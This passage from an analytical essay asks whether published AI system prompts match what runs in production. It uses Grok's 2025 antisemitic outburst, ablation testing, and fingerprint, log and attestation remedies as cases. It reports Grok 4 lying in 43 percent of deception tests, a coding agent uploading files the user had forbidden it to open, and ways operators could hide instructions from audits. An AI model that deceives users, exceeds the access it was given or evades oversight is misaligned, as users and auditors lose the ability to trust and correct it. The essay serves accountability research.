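The calculation also assumes that the tester recognizes the line's effect whenever it appears. If the tester misses it half the time, the number of questions needed doubles. For example, Anthropic expected the safeguards it briefly hid in Fable 5 to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, so a tester would have needed about 10,000 typical requests for a 95 percent chance of triggering them at least once. The tester would then have had to notice that one answer among 10,000 was worse than it should have been. An instruction can also go unnoticed when it affects a large share of replies, as the unpublished lines in Grok's prompt did until xAI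 quoted them in July 2025.

Choosing questions deliberately is much more efficient than asking at random. Someone who suspected a secret rule about Elon Musk could ask 20 questions about him and perhaps find out in an afternoon whether the rule exists. But this tests only one suspicion at a time, so finding no rule about Musk wouldn't show whether there are rules about other topics, such as tobacco or Taiwan.

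### Staged rollouts and brief edits

Companies often give a new version to a small share of users first. If 5 percent of accounts receive a new prompt, a tester with one account has a 5 percent chance of getting it. Asking 3,000 questions from that account won't help, because they all go to the same version. The tester would need about 59 accounts for a 95 percent chance that at least one had the new prompt, and more if the company chose accounts by country or subscription and the tester's accounts all had the same country and subscription type.

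Pooling results from many users can also mislead. If a tenth of accounts have the text, the marker that appears in 90 percent of replies with the text and 2 percent without it would appear in about 11 percent of replies across all accounts. A strong effect on a few accounts could then be mistaken for a weak tendency shared by all of them. Recording which account received each reply avoids this mistake.

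The version may even vary from one message to the next. Miao and colleagues note that a service can choose a model based on the prompt, the customer's tier, how busy the system is, or whether the request looks like part of an audit. They are describing dishonest resellers, and nothing suggests that Anthropic or xAI tries to recognize testers. But a company could send traffic to different versions for ordinary reasons of cost or capacity, which would affect a test in much the same way. *IMMACULATE* (2026), which proposes a different kind of audit, says that methods that judge a service only by its output are vulnerable to random substitution and typically need a large number of queries.

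Brief edits are hard to catch because they may be gone before anyone can test for them. The line that capped the length of Claude Code's messages was in its prompt for only four days in April 2026. Asking 3,000 random questions at one a minute would have taken just over two of those days. Grok's burst of replies about South Africa lasted a few hours. Tests run after such an incident examine whatever version replaced the faulty one, so the useful evidence is usually what people saved at the time, with the date and settings.

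### Coding agents whose prompts ship with the software

Coding agents are programming assistants that read and edit files and run commands. Many run on the user's own machine and assemble much of the context there before sending it to the company, so outsiders can read text that a chat app would keep on the server.

In Codex CLI, the version of Codex that runs in a terminal, the instructions for each model are files in the public code. Bolin explains that they come with the installed program. The text that the program adds during a session is also public. In April 2026 OpenAI added a feature that lets Codex keep working until it reaches a goal, and Willison could point to the two prompt files that the program inserts at the end of a turn.

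Anthropic doesn't publish Claude Code's prompt, but outsiders can read it anyway. In October 2025 Willison intercepted the prompt as it left his computer and found an instruction to consult Anthropic's online documentation when users ask about the product. Intercepted text is better evidence than a model's recitation of its prompt, because the model has no part in producing it. It is also better evidence of what was actually sent than the chat prompts on Anthropic's website, so someone investigating Claude Code may be in a stronger position than someone investigating the Claude app.

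Network traffic can reveal far more than the prompt. In July 2026, cereblab recorded what xAI's coding agent sent to the company from a machine holding test files with unique markers (*What xAI's Grok Build CLI Actually Sends to xAI*, 2026). The saved requests included the messages for the model and the model's name. They also showed that the program uploaded an entire project after the user had told it not to open any files, and cereblab recovered an unopened file word for word from the upload. In a test on a 12-gigabyte project, the program sent 192 kilobytes to the model and more than 5 gigabytes to storage before cereblab stopped it.

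The same investigation included a mistaken claim of absence. At first cereblab concluded that the largest uploads were failing, because a monitor attached to the main program had counted less than a megabyte leaving the machine. But the uploads came from a separate process that the monitor wasn't watching. The later recording of all the traffic proved the conclusion wrong, and cereblab withdrew it. The final write-up lists things the investigation did not prove, starting with whether xAI trained its models on the files, since traffic can't show what the company did with them after they arrived.

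Inspecting the program isn't enough either, because the company can change its behavior from the server. When Grok Build started, it fetched settings from xAI, and one of them turned uploads on. That setting stayed on even when cereblab switched off the option to help improve the model. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) reported that the uploads appeared to stop after the findings became public, without users installing an update. cereblab found that a server setting had disabled them. An earlier analysis of the program would then have been out of date, even though the program itself hadn't changed.

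SpaceXAI then released the source code. Its *Grok Build is Now Open Source* (2026) says readers can see "exactly how it works", including how the program assembles the context. Willison found the main prompt in the code, along with a second prompt for subagents, which handle parts of a task for the main agent. Only the subagent prompt includes an instruction not to reveal its contents to the user. The main agent would probably not have included that prompt if asked to recite its own.

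The published source may not match the program that people have installed. SpaceXAI's *Grok Build (grok)*, the introduction to the code, describes the source as "synced periodically" from the company's internal collection, so it can fall behind. The source includes a file that identifies the internal version it came from. A similar file would have been useful in xAI's archive of chatbot prompts. When Willison looked, the release had no earlier history, so outsiders couldn't use it to determine which prompt the program had used in June. A user who wants to be certain that the program matches the source can build it from the published code and run that version.

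Codex's settings can also differ between the installed program and the server. According to *Codex CLI Model Catalogue Architecture* (2026), Codex downloads a current catalog of models each time it starts, and this can change how much a model reasons by default without any update to the program. In late April 2026, users found that the catalog bundled with Codex set GPT-5.5's context window at 272,000 tokens, while the downloaded catalog set it at 400,000.

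The server can apparently replace the instructions as well. In December 2025 OpenAI made a change to the Codex code, *override instructions using ModelInfo (#7754)*, that lets the downloaded catalog include base instructions, which the program then uses instead of the ones it came with. The prompt file in the public code may therefore not be the text in use. OpenAI tested this with a feature that developers had to switch on, so the change doesn't show that ordinary users received different instructions.

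OpenAI's *Command line options* describes a command that prints the catalog currently available to Codex, and an option that prints only the bundled one. Users can compare the two, which should show whether the server has sent anything new. Chat apps don't give users a comparable way to check.

Even with Codex, outsiders cannot inspect the system message that OpenAI's server adds. Bolin ranks system messages above the developer's and the user's instructions, so the text with the most authority over Codex never passes through the user's machine. To confirm that text, outsiders would need evidence from the server, such as attestation or a public log.

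## Does the prompt text explain the behavior?

Sometimes a system prompt is enough to explain a reply without an experiment. On June 12, 2026, Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to comply with US export controls, then restored it on July 1. Claude Opus 5's training data ends before these events, so Anthropic described them in that model's system prompt, in a passage Willison quoted in August. If Opus 5 gives the right dates with web search off, and the user hasn't mentioned them, it almost certainly got them from the prompt.

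It is usually hard to tell whether the system prompt caused a disputed reply, because a model can produce a sneer, a conspiracy theory or a refusal without being instructed to.

### A fair test of one line

Suppose Dana complains about the sneer at her town council, and her complaint reaches an engineer who can see everything the model read. The engineer suspects that the line inviting dry humor caused it. She tests this by ablation, running Dana's conversation many times with the line and many times without it, with the same model version and tools. She reuses the saved newspaper article and forum post because new searches might return different pages partway through the test.

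Deleting a line also shortens the prompt and shifts everything after it, which might slightly affect the replies. A careful tester therefore adds a third set of runs, replacing the suspect line with an irrelevant one of similar length. She also alternates between the sets so that any change in the service during the day affects them all equally.

The engineer should write down what counts as a sneer before she reads any of the replies, and the people scoring them shouldn't know which were generated with the line in the prompt. Otherwise, a scorer who already blames the line will probably find contempt in a harmless remark about "the council's usual pace" when the line was included, and judge the same remark more leniently when it wasn't.

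Testing a long prompt line by line can produce false positives. If an engineer tests 60 lines that have no effect, and each test has a 5 percent chance of a false positive, she should expect about three. She can rule them out by retesting those lines on new runs. Removing one line at a time can also miss a real cause. If two lines both encourage humor, the model may keep joking when she removes either one, and she would have to remove both to see their effect.

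### When a line needs the right thread

The result also depends on which conversation the tester chooses. In an invented example, a company's bot has written some abusive replies to posts on a social network. Its prompt includes an instruction to match the tone of the thread. A tester runs the bot 200 times under each of four conditions, with the instruction present or absent and the thread hostile or neutral. The table shows the number of abusive replies in each condition.

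| | Hostile thread | Neutral thread |
|---|---|---|
| Line present | 30 of 200 (15 percent) | 1 of 200 (0.5 percent) |
| Line absent | 2 of 200 (1 percent) | 1 of 200 (0.5 percent) |

In the hostile thread, the line raises the rate of abuse by 14 percentage points, plus or minus about 5. If the line made no difference, a split as lopsided as 30 to 2 would occur less than once in a million tries. In the neutral thread, the line has no visible effect, since the difference between one abusive reply and two is too small to distinguish from chance.

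The line therefore produces the behavior only in combination with the hostile thread, which statisticians call an interaction. A tester who used only the neutral thread would have concluded that the line had no effect, while one who used only the hostile thread would have attributed the behavior to the line without learning that the thread also mattered.

Nobody can divide the blame between the line and the hostile thread, either. Without the line, the tester would expect about 2 abusive replies in the hostile thread instead of 30, so the line accounts for 28. With the line in a neutral thread, she would expect only 1, so the hostile thread accounts for 29. These add up to 57, more than the 30 abusive replies, because most of those replies needed both the line and the hostile thread.

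Even a company that tests a new prompt line carefully could easily miss an effect like this before releasing the bot. If one reply in 50 goes to a hostile thread, the bot would write about 8 abusive replies per 1,000 with the line and 5 without it. A tester sampling typical traffic would need roughly 13,000 runs with the line and as many without it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference.

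Deleting the line would have prevented nearly all the abuse, so "the prompt did it" is true in that sense, but it is incomplete. The company might still have good reason to treat the line as the fault, since it controls its own instructions and can't control what people post. It would also have to consider the model, a third factor that the table holds constant. If a different model gave one abusive reply in 200 with the same line and the same hostile thread, the first model's weights would be as necessary to the outcome as the line was.

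### xAI's account of July 2025

xAI's explanation of the "MechaHitler" posts describes an interaction of this kind. KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) reproduces its opening, in which the company traced the episode to an update in code "upstream of the @grok bot" and called this independent of the language model. The update had brought back old instructions that xAI no longer meant to use. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), it went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 and stayed in place for 16 hours.

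xAI ran "multiple ablations and experiments" and blamed the behavior on the three prompt lines that were missing from its public archive. These lines were instructions not to be afraid to offend, to match a post's tone and to keep replies engaging.

The company also proposed a mechanism. It wrote that in some circumstances the lines led Grok to set aside its core values to make a reply engaging, and that they also led it to reinforce any leanings users had already shown in a thread, including hate speech.

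The timing supports this account better than the outsiders' theory about the published lines. xAI had published those lines about 31 hours before the code update, whereas the bad replies appeared by the morning after the update. But xAI is the only source for the time of the update. The published lines may also have contributed, and xAI didn't disclose whether it had tested them.

It left out nearly everything else a reader would need to judge the experiments, including the number of runs, the model version, the threads used, and the rates of bad replies with and without each line. It also didn't explain what counted as a bad reply or whether the people scoring them knew which lines were present. "Multiple ablations" could mean thousands of scored replies, or an engineer spending an afternoon deleting lines and reading the output.

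xAI also didn't report whether any of the three lines did harm alone. Testing every combination of three lines, in both hostile and neutral threads, takes 16 arms. At 200 runs each, that is 3,200 short replies, which would be a small job for a company that serves a chatbot to the public.

Some of the evidence doesn't fit well with the idea that Grok was only mirroring hateful threads. If it was, the bad replies should have been largely confined to those threads, but Engadget reports that some of its Nazi references came without prompting. In exchanges quoted by Jewish Insider, Grok also attacked an account over its Jewish-sounding surname and explained that it was referring to a meme about such names. An instruction to match a thread's tone might explain the hostility, but Grok must have learned the meme in training or picked it up from other posts.

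The end of the outburst doesn't show what caused it either. xAI deleted the old instructions, but it also reworked the whole system around the bot and announced that it was now blocking hate speech before Grok posted. Any of these changes could have stopped the replies.

The three lines probably made the outburst more likely. xAI had full access to the system, and it blamed text that nobody outside the company knew about. But readers have to take the finding on trust, and they can't tell from it how large the effect was.

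### The weakness in the weights

The programmer Ian Bicking thought it credulous to blame a prompt. In a comment that Willison added to his July 10 post, Bicking argued that a small change to a system prompt can't push other companies' models into racism and Nazism. Even if the change did unlock the behavior, he added, this "speaks to a much looser approach to model safety by xAI".

Bicking's claim about other models is probably too strong. Jewish Insider mentions an Anti-Defamation League study from earlier in 2025 that found "concerning" anti-Israel and antisemitic bias in other leading models, including Meta's and Google's. But biased answers to test questions are far less extreme than praising Hitler in public, so the study doesn't refute him. A direct test would be to give several companies' models the three lines and the same threads. If Grok wrote 30 bad replies in 200 and the others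 wrote one or two, Bicking would be right about the difference between them.

His other point, which doesn't depend on that comparison, is that a prompt of a few sentences contains no antisemitic memes, so if the bot produces them, they must come from somewhere else. Training on a vast amount of text teaches a model many ways of writing, including how bigots write. Later training makes bigoted writing unlikely without erasing the model's ability to produce it, and a prompt can make it likely again.

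A prompt can lead to offensive replies without asking for them outright. The blogger Sean Goedecke argues that some personalities appear so often in training data that a model adopts them easily. He suspects that this is why Grok once answered a question about Musk in the first person, as if it were Musk. He guesses that xAI had told it to respond as Musk would, though he hadn't seen such an instruction. The same idea helps to explain Grok's behavior in July. People who announce online that they aren't afraid to offend the politically correct often go on to write something offensive. A model trained on many such posts may treat the same words in its prompt as a cue for what usually follows. How far it goes then depends on how well its later training restrains it.

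In Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*, Solomon Messing, a New York University professor who used to work at Twitter, argued that a change in training would explain the posts better than a system prompt would. If one prompt was all that kept Grok from Nazi rhetoric, he said, that would be like "attaching the wings to a plane with duct tape". He was discussing the published line about political incorrectness, because xAI hadn't yet named the other three. His argument supports building safeguards into training, but it doesn't show that Grok's weights changed that week. The posts started suddenly, as one would expect after a configuration change, although a company can also swap in new weights overnight.

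xAI denied having changed the weights. In August 2025 its head of legal affairs, Lily Lim, wrote to members of Congress that the incident had involved no alterations to the model's parameters, training data or fine-tuning, and that the underlying model "remained unaffected throughout". The lawmakers had asked why a reasonable observer shouldn't conclude that the replies reflected patterns in Grok's training data and weights. Lim's answer doesn't really meet the question. She described what had changed on July 7, and they were asking what had been there all along.

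Musk had already partly conceded the point on July 12, when he wrote in a post quoted by Maginative (2025) that he had spent several hours trying to fix Grok through its system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". The foundation model is the large trained model that the product runs on. His remark and Lim's letter can both be true, because the weakness could have been in weights that nobody changed that week.

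An ablation can also show that a suspicious line was suppressing a behavior. Codex's rule against goblins, for example, probably restrains a habit of mentioning them, so deleting the rule would presumably lead to more mentions. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to incentives in training and dates its start to GPT-5.1, several releases before the model that received the rule. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) connects the habit with a feature that lets users choose ChatGPT's personality.

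### Grok 4 and Musk's opinions

In the week of the July outburst, users noticed that the newly released Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's posts before giving an opinion. The obvious explanation was a secret instruction to agree with its owner.

Willison reproduced the behavior on his first attempt. He asked Grok whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians and demanded a one-word answer. Its visible reasoning showed that it searched X for posts from Musk's account only, and it answered "Israel". The result varied from run to run. When another user asked the same question, Grok searched for its own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine".

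He then had Grok output its system prompt and the instructions for its search tool, and found no mention of Musk in either. They included an instruction to look for sources representing all sides of a controversial question, which does not suggest consulting one man. His best guess was that Grok searched for Musk's views when asked for an opinion because it could identify xAI as its developer and Musk as xAI's owner.

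A model's recitation of its prompt is weak evidence that an instruction doesn't exist. But four days later xAI, which could read the real prompt, gave much the same explanation. The company had little reason to make it up, since admitting that the model deferred to Musk without being told to wasn't especially flattering.

The prompt may still have contributed to the searches for Musk. It began with a sentence identifying the model as Grok 4, built by xAI. If Willison's guess is right, the model started from that sentence, combined it with the fact, learned in training, that Musk owns xAI, and then used the search tool to look for him. Deleting the sentence in an ablation might well make those searches less common.

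The wording of the question also mattered. When Willison asked whom "one" should support, instead of whom Grok supported, Grok ran five searches and wrote a long comparison with a table. This was a single run of each version, so it is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that Grok searched for Musk's views when it needed an opinion of its own. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that users also found Grok didn't look up his views on the best type of mango.

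xAI responded by editing the prompt. The Decoder found a developer's comment in the revised text which explained that the old behavior was not the policy xAI wanted and that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". xAI evidently regarded the new instruction as a temporary patch for a tendency in the weights. A reader who saw only the patch might have assumed that it replaced an earlier instruction to follow Musk.

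### Did the published rules govern Grok's images?

In late December 2025, Grok began granting large numbers of requests on X to undress people in photographs that others had posted. Fortune (2026) reports that AI Forensics, a nonprofit, examined 20,000 images that Grok generated between December 25 and January 1. In about 400 (2 percent), the person appeared to be 18 or younger. Thirty showed young or very young women or girls in bikinis or transparent clothes.

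Critics soon found a line in xAI's published prompt that seemed to explain this. It told Grok that the words "teenage" and "girl" do not necessarily imply that someone is underage. Salvaggio (2026), in *Why Musk is Culpable in Grok's Undressing Disaster*, argued that this definition could lead the model to treat warnings about child abuse material as irrelevant to requests containing those words. He also suggested that, like telling someone not to think of an elephant, the line might make the model focus on the terms it was supposed to ignore.

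Salvaggio describes the line as a rule for generating images, but the surrounding text suggests it applies more broadly. *Safety Instructions*, posted by the GitHub user pre63, is an unofficial copy of a Grok 4 prompt, last updated on December 9, 2025. In it, the line is one of two examples under a general rule that Grok should "assume good intent" when answering queries unless it has evidence otherwise. The other example concerns invoices made with AI. The same instructions forbid Grok to help create sexual material involving children, including fictional depictions.

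pre63 doesn't explain where the copy came from. If it is accurate, it makes it more likely that the rule was still in use in December, after xAI had stopped updating its archive. But it is a prompt for the chat assistant, and the images came from the bot on X.

The rule's effect on images depends on how xAI connected the chat model to the image system. Usually, a chat model reads the request, decides whether to accept it, and passes a description to a separate image model. The copied prompt fits this arrangement, since it includes an instruction for Grok to ask for confirmation before generating an image. In that setup, the rule could matter a great deal, because a lenient chat model would pass on requests that a stricter one would refuse. But if the bot on X sent editing requests straight to the image model, the rule would have had no effect on them.

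xAI's archive doesn't settle this. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a summary of the archive, lists no prompt for an image model. When PBS asked the researcher Riana Pfefferkorn how the images were getting past Grok's safety systems, she replied that she had no visibility into what those systems were. Filters on images could also have failed, whatever the prompt told the chat model.

The wording of the requests is better evidence. Fortune's example, "put her in a transparent bikini", contains neither "teenage" nor "girl", so the line about those words gives Grok no guidance on it. Any sign of the person's age would be in the photograph. The broader instruction to assume good intent could apply to every request, so it is the more plausible cause. Critics focused on the narrower line, probably because it looks so damning beside the pictures.

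xAI could test both without creating a single image. It could disconnect the image model, give the chat model a set of forbidden requests with each rule present or absent, and count how many requests it tried to pass on. An outsider shouldn't attempt the same thing on the live product, because a successful test might produce illegal material.

The published text shows that xAI told its assistant to give users the benefit of the doubt in a sensitive area, and it is fair to ask the company why. The claim that this instruction caused the images is unproven. Salvaggio's main argument doesn't depend on that claim, since he also holds xAI responsible for publishing Grok's output automatically on X and for labeling explicit pictures when it could have blocked them.

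### Replaying a conversation through an API

An outsider can try to run an ablation by replaying the conversation through the company's API, which, unlike a chat app, lets them control the system prompt. They send the saved messages with the published prompt, then again with the suspect line removed, and repeat both many times.

Typing the suspect line into the app is a poor substitute for testing it in the system prompt, because the line then arrives as part of the user's message, where the same words can have a different effect. In *Position is Power* (2025), Neumann and colleagues gave six commercial models information about people from 50 demographic groups, sometimes in the system prompt and sometimes in the user's message. The models described people differently, and made different decisions about them, depending on where the information was.

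An API replay may be impossible because the company has retired the model, or inaccurate because the company is running different weights under the same name. The tester also has to reconstruct search results and stored memories, which is usually possible only if they were saved at the time.

Text that the provider adds before the developer's prompt is the same in both arms of a test, so it doesn't favor either, but it can hide an effect. The hidden GPT-5 instructions that Tommy Hughes extracted, if they are real, set fairly short answers as the default. Someone testing whether a line about brevity had made an app's replies curt would get short replies with and without the line, and might wrongly conclude that it had no effect.

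The prefix can also give the model the wrong date. OpenAI's API gives GPT-5 the current date, so a July conversation replayed in December would reach the model with a December date. The tester could put the July date in her own prompt, but the model would then have two conflicting dates.

The prefix could determine the result of a test on Grok. According to xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), the company used a system prompt to make that model refuse harmful requests and resist attempts to talk it out of refusing. It also filtered requests sent through the API. If a researcher added the three July lines after those safety instructions and saw no hateful replies, the instructions might have outweighed the lines, and the bot may not have had the same protection. Hateful replies would be stronger evidence, because lines that produced them despite the safety instructions could hardly be harmless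 in that model.

### How much system prompts change

Published experiments leave little doubt that system prompts can change behavior, but the size of the effect depends on the behavior and the model. CyberScoop reports that researchers at SplxAI, a security company, tested Grok 4 on more than 1,000 attack scenarios. They found that they could very easily get the model to produce detailed harmful content when it had no system prompt, and that good instructions made a real difference.

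xAI reported a strong effect on lying. To measure it, the company used a set of 1,000 questions that put a model under pressure to deceive. The tester records the answer, asks separately what the model believes, and counts a lie when the two conflict. The Grok 4 card states that adding instructions to the system prompt "sharply reduces" deception and political bias. But it gives only one rate of lying, 43 percent, and no figure for the model without the instructions. If the rate without them was 80 percent, they prevented nearly half the lies. If it was 50 percent, they prevented about one in seven.

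xAI says it had built the instruction to be honest into Grok 4, so the model apparently lied in 43 percent of these tests despite having that instruction in its prompt. An instruction in a published prompt is therefore weak evidence that the chatbot will follow it.

A line in the prompt can also lose its effect when the company trains a new model. For Grok 4, xAI relied heavily on a refusal policy in the system prompt. By April 2026, according to xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), it was training the newer model on examples of reasoning about the policy, then rewarding it for distinguishing harmful requests from benign ones. Deleting the policy from the prompt would probably have led Grok 4 to give many more harmful answers, but it might change very little for Grok 4.20, because that model's training would still lead it to refuse.

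## What would make a published prompt trustworthy?

In July 2025, three lines of Grok's working instructions were missing from xAI's GitHub page, and readers could not have discovered this from the page itself. Engineers already have methods that could expose such a gap. These methods mostly help show that the published text matches the production prompt and that it was in force in the conversation at issue, which are two of the four conditions for blaming a prompt. The other two are showing that the text made the behavior more likely, which still takes an experiment, and ruling out rival explanations, which requires knowing what else shaped the reply.

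### Publishing at the moment of deployment

The easiest improvement is to publish each prompt automatically as part of its release. The software that sends a new prompt to the live product would also send it to the public archive, with the time and the product's name, and would stop the release if the archive didn't accept it. Willison asked xAI for something like this after the July outburst.

The software would have to publish the right text, though. xAI traced the outburst to an update in code upstream of the bot, so the three lines may not have been in the file its staff considered the prompt. If so, a program that copied that file to GitHub every minute would still have missed them. It is safer to capture the instructions just before the model reads them and publish that text, including tool text but without users' private data.

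Automatic publication is a good safeguard against forgetting to publish a change, but it offers little protection against someone determined to hide one. The 3:15 a.m. edit that set Grok talking about South Africa would have become public within minutes if the person who made it had used the normal route. But that person had already broken the company's rules and might have bypassed the publishing software too.

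Exact times help establish which prompt was in use, except when several versions run at once. If a company tries a new prompt on 5 percent of its accounts, the archive can list both versions, but Dana can't tell which one was used for the reply she got.

### A fingerprint on every reply

The company could link a reply to a specific system prompt by attaching the prompt's hash to the reply. A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a text of any length. A common method, SHA-256, turns "hello" into a 64-character string beginning 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into one beginning 185f8db3. There is no publicly known way to write a different text with the same fingerprint as a given one.

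The fingerprint on Dana's reply would help only if she could find the prompt it matches. The company therefore needs a public list of every prompt it has deployed, and readers need to know that it can't quietly delete or backdate an entry.

An append-only log would let readers check that old entries haven't been changed or removed. The log's software hashes its entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until a single fingerprint represents the whole log. Changing any old entry would change that fingerprint, and anyone who had kept a copy of it could detect the change. To prove that one entry is in a log of a million, the operator needs to supply only about 20 fingerprints. Web browsers already rely on such logs to catch fraudulent website certificates. If Anthropic had kept one, readers could tell whether it removed the November 2025 entry for Haiku 4.5 from its page.

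The company would also sign the fingerprint so that it couldn't deny it later. *AEX* (2026) proposes signed receipts that tie a request sent through an API to the output that came back. The receipts work with existing formats, but they show only who vouched for that link, not which model or code ran. A company could sign a receipt bearing the published prompt's fingerprint and send the model a different text. That would be riskier than it is today, because users would have signed evidence of the lie.

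### Attestation and Apple's example

Attestation is meant to prevent an operator from lying about what software its server is running. The server's chip holds a secret key that the operator can't read. When the server starts, the chip takes a fingerprint of the software and signs it with that key. Anyone who trusts the chip's maker can then check what the server is running without trusting the operator.

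Apple has offered consumers a system of this kind, Private Cloud Compute, since 2024. It handles requests to Apple's AI features that are too demanding for an iPhone. Apple records the fingerprint of each version of the server software in a public append-only log and has promised to release the software itself for inspection within 90 days. Before an iPhone sends a request, it checks the servers' attestations and encrypts the request so that only servers running logged software can read it. Researchers can run the server software on a Mac, and Apple pays them for serious flaws they find.

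Apple built the system to protect privacy, so a chatbot company would have to adapt it. In Apple's design, the phone assembles the request, including the prompt, and the attestation covers the server software. A chatbot company could write server software that accepts a system prompt only if the prompt's fingerprint is in the log, and that attaches the same fingerprint to the reply.

Users would still have to trust somebody. Apple designs the chips, writes the software and operates the log, so its system protects better against a rogue employee than against Apple itself. Users would not have to trust a company as much if it used another firm's chips and an independent log.

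Opinions differ on how practical this is. *VET Your Agent* (2025) calls secure hardware typically infeasible for large API services, because they would have to change the software that serves their models. Apple has shown that a large company can do it, although it designed its servers for the purpose. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rates twenty methods for governing AI systems in use and classes attested replies as near-term, meaning that the technology exists but needs roughly two to three years of further work. Ansari also warns that such ratings hold only if the company running the system cooperates, which is in doubt when someone suspects a false prompt.

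Other researchers try to verify the model's calculations directly. *TOPLOC* (2025) describes a method designed to detect undisclosed system prompts, among other changes. The method records a compact fingerprint of the model's internal calculations, and a checker with the same weights can repeat the calculations and compare the results. In the paper's experiments, it detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision. It suits models with public weights, but for Claude or Grok, only the company or an auditor with access to the weights could run the check.

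*FlashProve-Next* (2026) aims to let anyone verify a reply from a closed model on an ordinary computer. It is designed to keep system prompts secret, so a company that wanted to show it had used a published prompt would also have to tie the proof to that prompt's fingerprint.

### Checking one reply

Suppose Dana's chatbot had a fingerprint on each reply, a public log and attestation, and she sent the sneer about the town council to a reporter. The check would go like this:

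1. Dana's app has saved a receipt with the reply. It contains the time, the product, the date that software put into the prompt's slot, the fingerprints of the prompt template and the reply, and the server's signature.
2. The reporter calculates the reply's fingerprint and compares it with the receipt. They match, so nobody has edited the reply since the server signed it.
3. The reporter downloads the published template and calculates its fingerprint, which also matches.
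4. The log's operator supplies proof that the template was in the log before Dana asked her question. The reporter compares the log's final fingerprint with a copy kept by a university.
5. The reporter checks the chip's signature and finds the server's software among the published versions. Its code calculates the fingerprint from the same template that it fills in and passes to the model.

The reporter now knows that the line inviting dry humor was in the chatbot's prompt when it gave the sneering reply. The forum post, Dana's earlier joke and the model's training are still possible causes. But an experimenter would have the exact prompt text, which outsiders replaying a conversation from a chat app don't have today.

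| Remedy | Published text matches production | Text was in force in this conversation | Text made the behavior more likely | No better rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic publication | Yes, if the company is honest and publishes the assembled text | Partly, because it gives times but not the version each user received | No | No |
| Fingerprint and public log | Yes, if the company fingerprints what it really sends | Yes, on the same condition | No | Partly, if the fingerprints cover the whole context |
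| Attestation | Yes, for the text that the attested software checks | Yes, for the same text | No | Partly, if it also identifies the weights and filters |

### What a dishonest operator could still do

Every step of the reporter's check could succeed even if a hidden instruction had produced the sneer. The operator could leave the published prompt untouched and put the hidden instruction in the description of the search tool, or in a reminder at the end of Dana's message. Neither addition would change the fingerprint if it covers only the core prompt. A harmless-looking line in the published prompt, such as "Follow the style guidance returned by the settings tool", could also let the company send the model any instructions without publishing them.

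The software should divide everything that enters the model into labeled parts and fingerprint each part by hashing it. Some parts are private, so the software should mix a random number into each one before hashing it. Otherwise someone could hash the names of towns until one matched the hash of the note in Dana's memory. Dana would receive the random number for her own data, and the company would keep the numbers for its confidential instructions.

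The reporter might then see that the model had also received a 4,000-character block whose text is secret. That would show that the published prompt was only part of the instructions, though it wouldn't explain the sneer. A court could later demand the block and check that the company hadn't altered it. Anthropic could use this method for the versions of its core prompt that it doesn't publish.

Even with these safeguards, the company could still deceive people. It could train the behavior into the weights, and a fingerprint of the weights would show only whether they had changed. It could log thousands of slightly different prompts so that nobody found the damaging one, even though it was public. It could also show Dana one log and the reporter another, which is why independent organizations need to keep copies and compare them. If only the company's own app can check a receipt, the app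 can report success whatever the result.

### Would the law keep companies honest?

AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters, wrote *Make The Prompt Public* after xAI released Grok's prompts in May 2025. The essay argues that ordinary corporate law would stop a company from publishing one prompt and using another. Car makers could lie about emissions and food companies about calories, but most companies are honest about most things because regulators, investors, journalists and customers punish an explicit lie more harshly than silence.

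The group would add legal protections for whistleblowers, such as those in a bill that Senator Chuck Grassley had proposed. If a chief executive published one set of values for an AI and had staff train it on another, an employee could report this and collect a reward. The company would face at least a charge of securities fraud.

The essay also proposes a way to handle text too dangerous to publish, such as a list of secret bomb-making techniques. The company would black out the passage, explain what it covers, and have outside experts confirm that it contains nothing else. This is better than leaving the passage out without notice, because readers can see where something is missing. A logged fingerprint of the full text would also prevent the company from changing the passage after the experts approved it.

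This argument is persuasive for deliberate lies that take many people to carry out. Training a model on secret values takes a team, any member of which might talk, while hiding a line in a prompt may take only one person. The essay concedes that a patient company could evade prompt transparency by training the manipulation into the model, so it also calls for companies to publish the values they train for.

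Fraud law is much less effective against error and neglect, which probably explain more of the known mismatches between published and actual prompts so far. A fraud case generally requires that someone knew a statement was false or was reckless about it. If an xAI employee forgot to copy three lines to GitHub, there was no lie to punish and no secret for a whistleblower to reveal. The people who edited the bot's prompt may never have looked at the public copy.

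xAI's halted updates are harder still to reach through fraud law, because a page that correctly gives the date of its last update is out of date but not false. The threat of liability could even make things worse. If the law punishes lies more than silence, a cautious lawyer will advise the company to promise less. Anthropic's statement that its published prompt applies to "some chats" is useful to readers, but it is also very hard to prove false.

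Consumer-protection law suits honest mistakes better. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against a misleading claim without proving that the company meant to mislead. But it would have to show that the claim mattered to consumers, and few people choose a chatbot because its published prompts are accurate. A rule that set a deadline for publishing every change, such as one day, would deal with neglect more directly, because a company that missed the deadline would be in breach whatever its reason.

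### Outside audit

An auditor can examine text that a company won't show the public. *AISPA* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers submit their system prompts to independent reviewers before release. The reviewers would keep the text confidential, judge it against common standards and issue certificates whose status anyone could look up.

They tried their standards on prompts from 88 commercial products. Claude Opus 4.6 picked out candidate passages, and six trained annotators screened them. Three experts made the final decisions and labeled an instruction as working against users only if all three agreed. Only 74 of the 2,420 final labels were for problematic instructions, but 34 of the 88 products had at least one. Anthropic did best, with an average of 62.3 protective labels and 0.1 problematic ones per product. This result is slightly awkward because an Anthropic model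 made the first pass, although people checked its choices.

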